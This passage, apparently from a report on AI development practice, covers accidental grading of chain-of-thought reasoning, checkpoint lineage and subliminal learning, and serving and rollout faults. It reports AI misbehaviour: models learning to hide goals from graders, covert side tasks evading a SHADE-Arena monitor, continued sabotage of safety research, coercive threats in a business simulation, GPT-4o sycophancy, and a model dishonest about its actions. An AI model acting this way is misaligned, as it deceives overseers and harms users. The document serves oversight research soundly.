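For rare faults, the last column is very close to 3 divided by the share. An audit of 100 samples that finds nothing is therefore good evidence that a fault affects less than about 3 percent of episodes, but there is more than a one-in-five chance that it would miss a fault as common as the one in GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The formula assumes that the reader recognizes the fault. Redwood says that 100 samples would probably have revealed the 8 percent fault if the person reading them knew that graders weren't supposed to see the reasoning. Someone looking only for wrong scores could read an affected sample without noticing the fault. If readers miss the fault in half of the affected samples, the audit needs to cover about twice as many samples.

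It also assumes that the samples come from the whole run. Anthropic's fault was confined to three kinds of tasks, so an audit of only coding episodes would have missed it, however many episodes it included. Before training starts, there may be no representative set of episodes. An audit of an earlier model can still protect the next one, and Redwood thinks Anthropic could have kept the fault out of Mythos Preview this way.

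Reading a few samples from every environment is usually better than drawing samples at random from all episodes. If an environment's code always sends the reasoning to the grader, one sample from that environment will reveal the fault, even if the environment supplies only 0.01 percent of the training. Random sampling is still useful for finding faults that appear only under certain conditions, such as when the software cuts an overlong answer in the wrong place.

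In a run of 10 million episodes, 0.01 percent is still 1,000 episodes. Redwood thinks that even such a small exposure could have influenced Opus 4.6 because it came near the end of training. It suggests that audits pay special attention to the most influential parts of a run.

### Changing only the reasoning

Redwood also proposes an automated test that can cover many more episodes than people could read. The test changes only the chain of thought in a finished episode, then reruns the reward code. If the grader doesn't have access to the reasoning, the score shouldn't change.

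Language-model graders may give slightly different scores to the same text, so the software first has to measure this variation. Suppose a grader scores one unchanged episode five times and gives it 7, 7, 8, 7 and 7. The software then replaces the reasoning with a version in which the model says it will fake its results, and the grader gives 3, 4, 3, 3 and 4. The drop is much larger than the normal variation, so the grader must be reading the reasoning. Scores of 7, 8, 7, 7 and 7 would have shown no effect from that particular change.

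The choice of replacement text matters because mild rewording could leave a grader's score unchanged even if an open admission of cheating would lower it. The software should therefore try several alarming statements as replacements, including the kinds that developers most want a monitor to see.

The software could test for exposure directly by putting a random string in the reasoning, like the canary strings that protect test questions, and searching the grader's input for it. This would catch the fault even if the reasoning didn't affect the grader's score. It would miss a program that summarized the reasoning before passing it on, though the scoring test might catch that.

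A reader commenting on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* called this kind of error a solved problem in software. Developers routinely write *integration tests*, which check that separate parts of a program work together, and run them automatically before each release. A test with a planted string would fit easily among these. It is probably harder to make sure that every team's environments go through the test and that nobody can start a run when it has failed.

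This works only if someone specifies what each grader may read. For example, the approved baseline could allow the grader for an office task to read the prompt, the finished document and the record of the model's actions, but not the model's reasoning. Software can then compare this list with the text the grader actually receives.

### Whether the exposure changed Claude

Giving reward code access to a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily affect training. Another commenter on Redwood's post argues that it shouldn't have mattered in Anthropic's case, because a program can verify the results of office and computer tasks. If the code checks only whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, the text of the model's reasoning can't change the score.

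Other commenters doubted that the scoring was so simple. A grading model may have instructions to penalize bad intentions as well as wrong answers, and even one that judges only task completion might mark down a model whose reasoning includes a plan to cheat. Anthropic disclosed that preference models saw the reasoning in some cases, which partly supports this view. The 8 percent figure is therefore best read as the share of episodes in which the reasoning could have affected the reward, and the share in which it did could be much smaller.

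Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers some effect plausible. In SHADE-Arena, a relevant test, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8 percent of attempts with long chains of thought, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. The accident could have contributed, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable generally. On a similar test that Anthropic considers closer to its employees' real use of the model, the results were about the same as for Claude Opus.

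Exposure dropped from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, but a commenter who looked through the later system card found no significant difference between the two models in SHADE-Arena results or on a set of monitorability tests. Opus 4.8 was less able than other recent Claude models to control what it wrote in its chain of thought, which is good for monitoring. The comparison is weak evidence in either direction, because the two models differ in other ways and both may have learned from the outputs of earlier models.

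To measure the effect properly, Anthropic would have to train the same model again without the fault. That would be expensive for a whole frontier model, but repeating only the affected stage could still help.

### OpenAI's evidence and what it can't exclude

OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the model's monitorability score was unaffected. It didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, but that model's score stayed fairly constant during the affected part of the original run. OpenAI has published data and code for many of its monitorability tests, so other developers can use them.

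OpenAI also compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. The two kinds agreed with each other about as often as two graders that couldn't see the reasoning and had slightly different prompts. Finally, OpenAI ran experiments to find out how much grading of this kind it takes to change a model's reasoning. In all but one, the training affected more samples than it had in any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured still didn't change substantially.

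OpenAI concluded that the accident probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Redwood Research mostly agrees, and says the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models. Its remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for OpenAI's tests to detect.

For example, two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3 percent of the time. If seeing the model's reasoning changed a grader's score in 1 percent of cases, the effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement. But a frontier training run is so large that a consistent 1 percent effect might still affect what the model learns.

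Redwood also describes a hypothetical case in which the model mentions a desire for power in 0.1 percent of the affected episodes. The grader marks it down only in those episodes, and the model gradually stops mentioning the desire without losing it. The rest of its reasoning stays the same, so its monitorability score doesn't change. Redwood thinks this general kind of suppression is plausible but unlikely, with perhaps a 3 percent chance.

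In this example, 0.1 percent of 1.5 percent is 0.0015 percent of all episodes, or 15 in a million. Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake. It argues that the training, even scaled down to that fraction, could exceed the amount in almost any published experiment on how quickly grading damages monitorability. The correct figure weakens that argument for this example, though Redwood's figure would be right for a grader that reacts to the reasoning 1 percent of the time. OpenAI could settle the question by disclosing how much reinforcement learning it did, but that information is commercially sensitive.

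OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered the example unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. They may well have read enough episodes to notice if the model had talked about wanting power. OpenAI could test this by repeating its experiments with a model that occasionally mentions a bad goal and measuring how soon it stops mentioning it. Redwood also asks for the average difference in reward between graders that see the reasoning and graders that don't, relative to how much the reward normally varies. This would be a more sensitive measure than how often the graders agree.

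Even in Redwood's example, monitoring could still work fairly well, because a model that had stopped mentioning its goals might have to reason openly about a complicated harmful action to carry it out. The accident would mostly have destroyed early evidence that a developer could have used to find and fix problems with the model before release.

OpenAI's case is more convincing to readers who trust the company. Redwood finds the post very reasonable if the missing details support OpenAI's conclusion, but not at all convincing if OpenAI chose what to report in order to reassure people. OpenAI answered Redwood's most important questions by adding information to the post, which is a good argument for having outsiders review such claims before publication.

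### Other ways to lose readable reasoning

Preventing accidental grading won't be enough to keep a model's reasoning informative. Redwood thinks two other influences could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI: training on text from earlier models, whose reasoning may already have been unreliable, and habits a model learns when its answers are graded, which can spread to its reasoning. Anthropic mentions a related problem with Mythos Preview, which sometimes writes text that looks like reasoning in its answers, where graders are supposed to see it.

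Training settings that seem unrelated to a model's reasoning can also affect it. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained a model in a coding environment with known flaws and told it not to exploit them, but it learned to do so anyway. One run used a *KL penalty*, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its starting version. The model's reasoning didn't match its actions in that run, but it did in a run without the penalty. These were only two runs, so the difference may not hold in general.

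Redwood therefore warns AI companies and activists against focusing too much on accidental grading. The warning is sensible, but the fault is still worth fixing when a fix might take only a few weeks. If a model starts to reveal less in its reasoning, investigators will need to know what its graders could read, the KL penalty, and the source of any transcripts it learned from.

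## Tracing which checkpoint came from which

The larger of Anthropic's accidental-grading faults reached four Claude models, and later models may have trained on text those four generated. To find every model a fault could have affected, a developer has to know which checkpoints it has and what went into each one. Identifying a checkpoint can be hard because developers often use one name for several.

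### Several checkpoints with one name

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, also called Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

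The newer checkpoint succeeded twice as often, but with so few attempts the difference could easily be chance. Nine of the 20 attempts succeeded. If the two checkpoints were equally good, those nine successes would fall at random among the 20 attempts, and the probability that exactly *k* of them belonged to the older checkpoint would be:

C(10, *k*) × C(10, 9 − *k*) ÷ C(20, 9)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Adding the counts for every split at least as uneven as 3 to 6, in either direction, gives 62,120 ÷ 167,960, or about 0.37, so two equally capable checkpoints would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. This calculation is Fisher's exact test. To reliably tell a success rate of 30 percent from one of 60 percent, AISI would need more than 40 attempts with each checkpoint.

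The newer checkpoint also finished a harder simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. If the older checkpoint also had 10 attempts at it, a combined test of both simulations gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but still not conclusive.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) offers better evidence from a larger set of tests, combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. On this measure, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, while an early internal checkpoint was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI points out that people who argued Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 weren't necessarily wrong, because some of the published results came from the early checkpoint.

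Safety results can also differ between checkpoints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a test in which outside testers gave the model a transcript where it had already begun to sabotage AI safety research. An earlier checkpoint continued the sabotage in 12 percent of cases and a later one in 7 percent, compared with 3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says both checkpoints were unreleased, so neither figure is a result for the released model.

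Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses, also tested an earlier version. It found that this version was much more aggressive than Opus 4.6, and that the model made a competitor dependent on it for supplies and then threatened to cut them off. Anthropic regrets that it couldn't provide the final model for this test. Based on other internal tests, it expects the final model to behave at least modestly better, but most of those tests didn't combine long tasks with several competing agents.

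Results from an early checkpoint can still be useful. Anthropic's employees began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the system card came out. Anyone assessing the risk from that internal use needs results for the version the employees used, even if the final model behaves better.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick caused a dispute over the same problem in April 2025. Meta advertised the model's second place on LMArena, a website that ranks models by asking people to vote between pairs of anonymous answers. But the version on LMArena was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, and the version people could download ranked far lower when LMArena added it. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, though LMArena said it should have made the difference clearer. If Meta had published a hash of the tested model's weights with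 the score, anyone who downloaded the released model could have noticed that it didn't match.

### Hashes and signatures

Developers usually split a large checkpoint across many files, and a working model also needs its tokenizer and a configuration file. Hashing each of these files, then hashing the list of hashes, gives one fingerprint for the whole model.

Two checkpoints with different hashes could be one training step apart, completely unrelated, or the same weights saved in different formats. The record therefore also needs metadata, including the run and step that produced the checkpoint, its parent, and any conversion since then.

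Some fine-tuned models need two hashes. In *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), developers freeze the original weights and train a small add-on called an adapter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula for each matrix of weights:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α* ÷ *r*) × *BA*

*W*₀ is the original matrix, *B* and *A* are two thin matrices that training adjusts, *r* is the adapter's rank (the width of those thin matrices), and *α* controls the size of the change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 adapter has about 65,000 numbers to train instead of 17 million. The same adapter on a different base gives a different model, so the adapter's hash alone doesn't identify the result.

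A *digital signature* shows who published the files, which a hash alone can't do, by linking the hash to an identity. The signer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those files.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a specification for signing AI models. The signer lists every file in the model with its hash, then signs the whole list. The list can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. A user can then detect a missing file as well as an altered one. OpenSSF considers this especially important because the team that trains a foundation model often isn't the team that deploys it.

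IBM signs some of its Granite models with a tool that Sigstore announced in *Taming the Wild West of ML*, although IBM still calls the feature experimental. In *Signature verification*, IBM tells users to check that granite.preview@ibm.com signed the files. The tool makes users specify the identity they expect, which matters because an attacker could tamper with a model and then sign it under another identity.

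A valid signature can't show that the signer trained the model, that the model came from a particular parent, or that anyone tested it. Anthropic could sign both checkpoints that AISI tested, and both signatures would be valid. A user could tell which checkpoint a result described only if the test report included that checkpoint's hash.

Sharif makes a related criticism in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. Signing through Sigstore covers stored model files, but not where the training data came from or what the model later produces. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for listing software components, can record a model's lineage but provide no cryptographic way to verify it.

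Adding the dataset to the signed list wouldn't fix this, because signing a model and a dataset together doesn't prove that the model was trained on that dataset. OpenSSF also plans to support optional annotations, where a developer could name the parent checkpoint. If that claim later turned out to be false, the signature would at least show who made it.

### The lineage graph

A checkpoint's *lineage* is the record of the checkpoints, data and other models it descends from. It forms a graph, with an arrow from each parent to its children, because one model can have several parents. The invented example below extends the family of ft-031, the fine-tuned model whose manifest appeared earlier.

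| Model | What it came from | How |
|---|---|---|
| base-07 | Web text, code and other data | Pretraining |
| ft-031 | base-07 | Fine-tuning |
| chat-1 | ft-031 | Reinforcement learning |
| code-1 | base-07 | Continued training on code |
| merge-1 | chat-1 and code-1 | Averaging their weights |
| small-1 | New random weights, with chat-1 as its teacher | Distillation |
| base-08 | New random weights, with some training text written by chat-1 | Pretraining |

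*Merging* combines the weights of two or more models without further training. Each weight in merge-1 could be half of chat-1's value plus half of code-1's, and the record should include those proportions. *Distillation* trains a student model to imitate a teacher, often by matching the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next token.

Suppose an investigator finds poisoned examples in the dialogue data for ft-031. The model chat-1 started from ft-031's weights, so it could have inherited a backdoor, and merge-1 could have inherited it from chat-1. The backdoor could also have reached small-1, which was trained to imitate chat-1, and base-08, which was trained on text that chat-1 generated. Including ft-031, five models are suspect. The investigator can rule out this fault in base-07 and code-1 because neither descends from ft-031.

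If the developer had recorded only which weights each model started from, the search would have found only ft-031, chat-1 and merge-1. The other two models started from new random weights, so they would have looked unrelated.

Each manifest lists only a model's parents, so to find a model's children, the developer has to be able to search every manifest for that model's hash. The developer also needs to know the step at which each child branched off, because an early checkpoint of ft-031 would have been trained on fewer of the poisoned examples, or none.

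The investigator uses the list of suspects to decide which models to test, and which to stop using as parents until the tests are finished. A model on the list may not have the fault. Averaging the weights could have weakened the backdoor in merge-1, and the text that chat-1 wrote for base-08 might never have contained the trigger.

OpenAI's goblin habit spread between models in a similar way, through model outputs that became fine-tuning data. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons that were the same kind of verbal tic, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search doesn't establish how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from those examples, and it was possible only because the fault left recognizable words in the data.

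### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pass on a trait through text that has no visible connection to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. In their main experiment, they give a teacher model an instruction such as "You love owls" in its system prompt. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers and discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. They then fine-tune a student model, built from the same base model, on the remaining answers. The student never receives the instruction about owls, but afterwards it often names the owl as its favorite animal.

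The original experiments tested misalignment as well as a harmless liking for owls. Training on numbers generated by a misaligned teacher made students more likely to give harmful answers, even though a person screening the data would have found only lists of numbers.

Cloud and colleagues found little or no transfer between models that started from different weights, and they gave a mathematical explanation. The teacher differs from the base model by some change to its weights, which affects both its favorite animal and, very slightly, its choice of numbers. If a student starts from the same base and learns to reproduce those numbers, a small training step moves its weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's change, so the student also picks up some of the preference. This is not guaranteed for a student that starts from different weights.

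Later work suggests that a shared base makes the transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students on numbers from teachers with a favorite animal, and trained control students on numbers from unmodified models. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did.

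| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

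Even the lower percentages are well above chance. But the effects in the bottom rows are usually tiny, and the strongest ones for Pythia often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. Most of the models had only 160 million parameters, and the traits were mainly favorite animals, so the results may not carry over to frontier models.

Shared starting weights mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. In this experiment, the student wrote continuations of ordinary documents, the researchers excluded any that mentioned the animal, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The teacher wrote none of the training text, so even a complete archive of that text would not show that the teacher had been involved.

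A developer needs a record of where a teacher model's training data came from, even after testing the teacher. Tang and colleagues made teachers by fine-tuning them on documents that presented bears as a popular animal. When those statements were moved from the end of each document to the start, the teachers' preference for bears was about as strong, but they passed much less of it on to their students. The effect also depended on the student's checkpoint. Training on numbers generated by a teacher based on one intermediate Pythia checkpoint affected later checkpoints more than that checkpoint itself. A developer who finds that a dataset is harmless for one checkpoint therefore can't assume that it's harmless for the next.

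### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. In their experiments it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. One student model, trained with Qwen's default prompt, mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers to questions about animals. With an empty prompt, that fell to 12.9 percent, close to its 8.9 percent before training.

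Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute part of this. They found that each rank needs its own learning rate, and that with the learning rate tuned, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher model that favored cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favorite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student with all its weights trained.

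But the effect doesn't appear to be purely a LoRA artifact. Tang and colleagues got it in a small Pythia model while training all its weights. Students also became more likely to acquire the preference when trained with more unique examples, or with penalties that keep a model close to its starting weights, which developers might use to prevent unwanted changes. Nief and colleagues' finding about prompts is still a good reason to test a student under the prompts it trained with as well as the ones users will have.

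The choice of questions matters too. Feng and colleagues found that many student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favorite animal in one word, but still mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers. A test of only direct questions would have missed this.

Lineage has to include the models that generated training data. For each synthetic dataset, the record should contain the generating checkpoint's hash, its system prompt and the filters applied to the output. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on synthetic data from other models, so this would add several arrows to its lineage graph. The graph will never be complete, because web pages now contain a lot of text from unidentified models. But a developer can record every model it deliberately used, and text from those models is probably more concentrated in the training data than text from any other model.

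### Testing for descent when records are missing

A lineage record can also be wrong. PolyPythia is a published set of small models that includes some meant to differ only in their random starting weights. Tang and colleagues discovered that these weights hadn't come from different seeds, and had to train replacement models. Researchers who relied on the description would have wrongly assumed that the models started from different weights.

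Researchers can sometimes recover part of a model's history from its weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models started from independent random weights. The test relies on the order of hidden units within a layer, which is arbitrary because swapping two units, along with their connections, leaves the model's output unchanged. Training normally preserves this order, so unit 12 in a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 12 in its parent.

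The test matches each unit in one model with its most similar counterpart in the other. Matched units tend to have the same positions if the models are related, whereas every ordering is equally likely if the models are independent. Five units have 120 orderings, so an unrelated pair would line up perfectly once in 120 times. Real layers have thousands of units, which makes a close match by chance almost impossible.

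This gives the test a known false-alarm rate. If an investigator treats any probability below 1 percent as evidence of a relationship, the test will wrongly flag about 1 percent of independent pairs. Zhu and colleagues tried it on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture, and it identified all 69 related pairs. With only 69 related pairs, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 4 percent, or somewhat more because the same models appear in many pairs. The test also linked Llemma to Llama 2, its starting point, despite 750 billion tokens of further training. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2-70B.

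Someone can hide a model's origin from this version by shuffling the hidden units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that first matches up the two models' units. The second version lacks an exact false-alarm rate, but its results for 141 independent pairs were close to what an exact test would give. It also detected related models after the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch, and identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had gone into Llama 3.2-3B.

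These tests need both models' weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that needs only the models' outputs. The tester gives the same prompts to the suspected child, the suspected parent and several unrelated models, then counts how often each of the others matches the child's output. To count as the parent, the suspected parent has to match significantly more often than the unrelated model that matches most often.

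Suppose the suspected parent matches 48 percent of the child's outputs and the best unrelated model matches 40 percent. With 100 prompts, that gap is about 1.1 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 prompts, it is about 3.6 times its standard error, which is strong evidence that the parent is unusually similar to the child. The error rate also depends on the comparison models. If the suspected parent and child were trained on similar data and the other models weren't, the test could give a false positive for descent.

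Neither method can replace a record of which model generated the training data. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled student as independent if it started from its own random weights, so their test would find small-1 and base-08 in the example above independent. If a student started from the same base as its teacher, the test would find it related to the teacher and to every other model built on that base, so an investigator still would not know which of them had generated the numbers.

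## Controlling changes to the system that serves the model

Two users can get noticeably different behavior from the same checkpoint because the serving system also affects every answer. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that Claude had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three product changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

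### Why identical weights can give different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. The weights produce a score for every possible next token, and the serving system converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random. The probability of token *i* depends on its score, *z*ᵢ, and on a setting called the *temperature*, *T*:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ ÷ *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ ÷ *T*)

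A token that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be picked at a temperature of 1 and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the system takes the most probable token. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before picking. In *top-p sampling*, the system keeps just enough of the most probable tokens for their combined probability to reach a threshold. Claude's threshold is typically 0.99 or 0.999, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

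Rounding can also change which token the model chooses. Anthropic's models calculate these probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, but the processor in Google's TPU chips works in 32 bits. The compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, had switched some operations to 32 bits to make them faster, causing a fault that Anthropic first noticed in December 2024. In a simplified example, the leading token has a probability of 0.3010, which bf16 rounds to about 0.3008. One part of the program finds the highest probability in 32 bits, and another keeps only tokens whose rounded probability is at least that high. The program therefore drops the leading token, because 0.3008 is less than 0.3010.

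Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and tries to get the same quality from all of them. This is hard to guarantee. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team behind Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, found slightly worse performance on some older hardware and stopped using it. Routing can also affect quality, because it determines which machine answers each request.

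Editing the system prompt can change a model's tone or opinions without any training. A safety classifier gives each request or answer a risk score, and the system blocks anything above a threshold. If someone raises the threshold, riskier requests reach the model even though its weights haven't changed.

Products such as Codex have further settings, including how long the model reasons and how much of the earlier conversation it receives. When a conversation gets too long, Codex has the model summarize it and continue from the summary. Tibo reports that performance fell as the number of summaries in a session rose.

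### Releasing a change in stages

With so many interacting parts, tests before release will miss some faults. Developers therefore release changes gradually and keep the old version ready.

Engineers should first record a baseline of the whole serving configuration, including the weights' hash, code, precision, prompt and classifier thresholds. They then run the old and new versions on the same questions. If the results are good, they give the new version to a small *canary* group of users. In an *A/B test*, they choose this group at random to compare it fairly with everyone else. They then increase the new version's share of users in steps, with a *soak period* at each step to give slow faults time to appear.

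Testing a change on a small group of users can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 2 percent of normal answers and half of faulty ones. If a change makes 0.8 percent of answers faulty, the overall thumbs-down rate rises from 2 percent to about 2.4 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this rise at the usual 5 percent significance level, the developer needs about 23,000 rated answers from each version.

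Monitoring has to continue after the full release. Engineers can run tests on the live system and compare the timing of complaints with a dated list of changes. If they find a serious fault, they *roll back* to the last good version. That requires the complete old configuration, because an old prompt combined with new code may be a system nobody has tested. Knight Capital made its losses worse when it attempted a rollback.

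### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

In August and September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse.

| Fault | Models affected | Began | Fixed or rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | August 5 | September 4, reaching every platform by September 18 |
| Wrong setting produced stray characters and code errors | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 | September 2 |
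| Compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 or 26 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

The routing fault initially affected 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed work among its servers made the fault much worse, and it affected 16 percent of requests in the worst hour on August 31. About 30 percent of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had constant trouble while others noticed nothing.

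The compiler bug appeared after engineers removed the temporary workaround for the December 2024 fault, whose cause they thought they had fixed. The workaround had also been hiding this second bug, which was in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, and the bug could appear or disappear when engineers turned on their debugging tools. Even a note explaining the workaround, like Naval Reactors' "Why?" documents, would have covered only the fault that engineers knew about. Removing an old workaround therefore needs as much testing as adding new code.

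Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary groups. It does not name who approved these changes or suggest that anyone bypassed those checks. The evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation and opened its investigation only late in the month. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the server change, but staff didn't immediately connect the two. A good status record would have made the connection easier to see.

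Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the live system. It added tests for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient.

User complaints are a poor way to detect a broken safety classifier, because most users never send a request that it should block, and those who do may be pleased to get an answer. Developers need to regularly send such requests to the live system themselves.

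### The 2026 changes to Claude Code

One of the Claude Code changes was a deliberate trade-off between intelligence and speed. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the program sometimes took so long that it seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had produced slightly less intelligent answers with much shorter waits. Anthropic explained the change within the product and let users switch back, but most kept the new default. It reversed the change on April 7 after complaints.

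On March 26, engineers shipped an update meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The update had passed several human and automated code reviews, automated tests, and use by staff. The bug lasted 15 days. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most of those.

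Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the related code repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not.

The last change, made on April 16, added an instruction to the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. During the investigation, staff ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3 percent drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. It now promises to run broad tests on each model for every change to this prompt, and to use soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude less intelligent.

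Anthropic also wants more of its employees to use the exact public version of Claude Code. OpenAI had moved all its employees to the public Codex setup during its own investigation in October 2025. The Codex team also removed over 60 *feature flags*, switches that turn parts of a program on or off. Sixty independent switches allow about a billion billion combinations, too many to test.

### The GPT-4o update

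In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it much more *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The fault was in the weights, but the staged release was supposed to catch it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

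The offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but hands-on testing didn't specifically cover sycophancy and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI chose the positive results over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

The A/B test was weak evidence because its measures included the same kind of votes that had helped train the model. People often like flattery, so more thumbs-up votes could mean the model was more useful or just more flattering. A test should measure something the training didn't directly reward.

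The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch, even if the measurements looked good. In September 2026 it canceled a model's planned release for similar reasons. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead without asking permission. The cancellation is consistent with OpenAI's promise, but one case isn't enough to establish how reliably the company keeps it.

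### The Grok incidents

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February 2025, X users noticed that its system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction after users complained. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed an employee and said the system was "working as it should" because users could read the prompts. But the instruction had already gone live, so xAI still needed a way to block similar changes before they reached users.

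At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, somebody changed Grok's prompt again. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how, for several hours that day, Grok publicly answered X users' unrelated questions with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat quotes xAI's statement that the change was unauthorized and circumvented its review process for prompts. xAI didn't identify the person or explain how they did it. It promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

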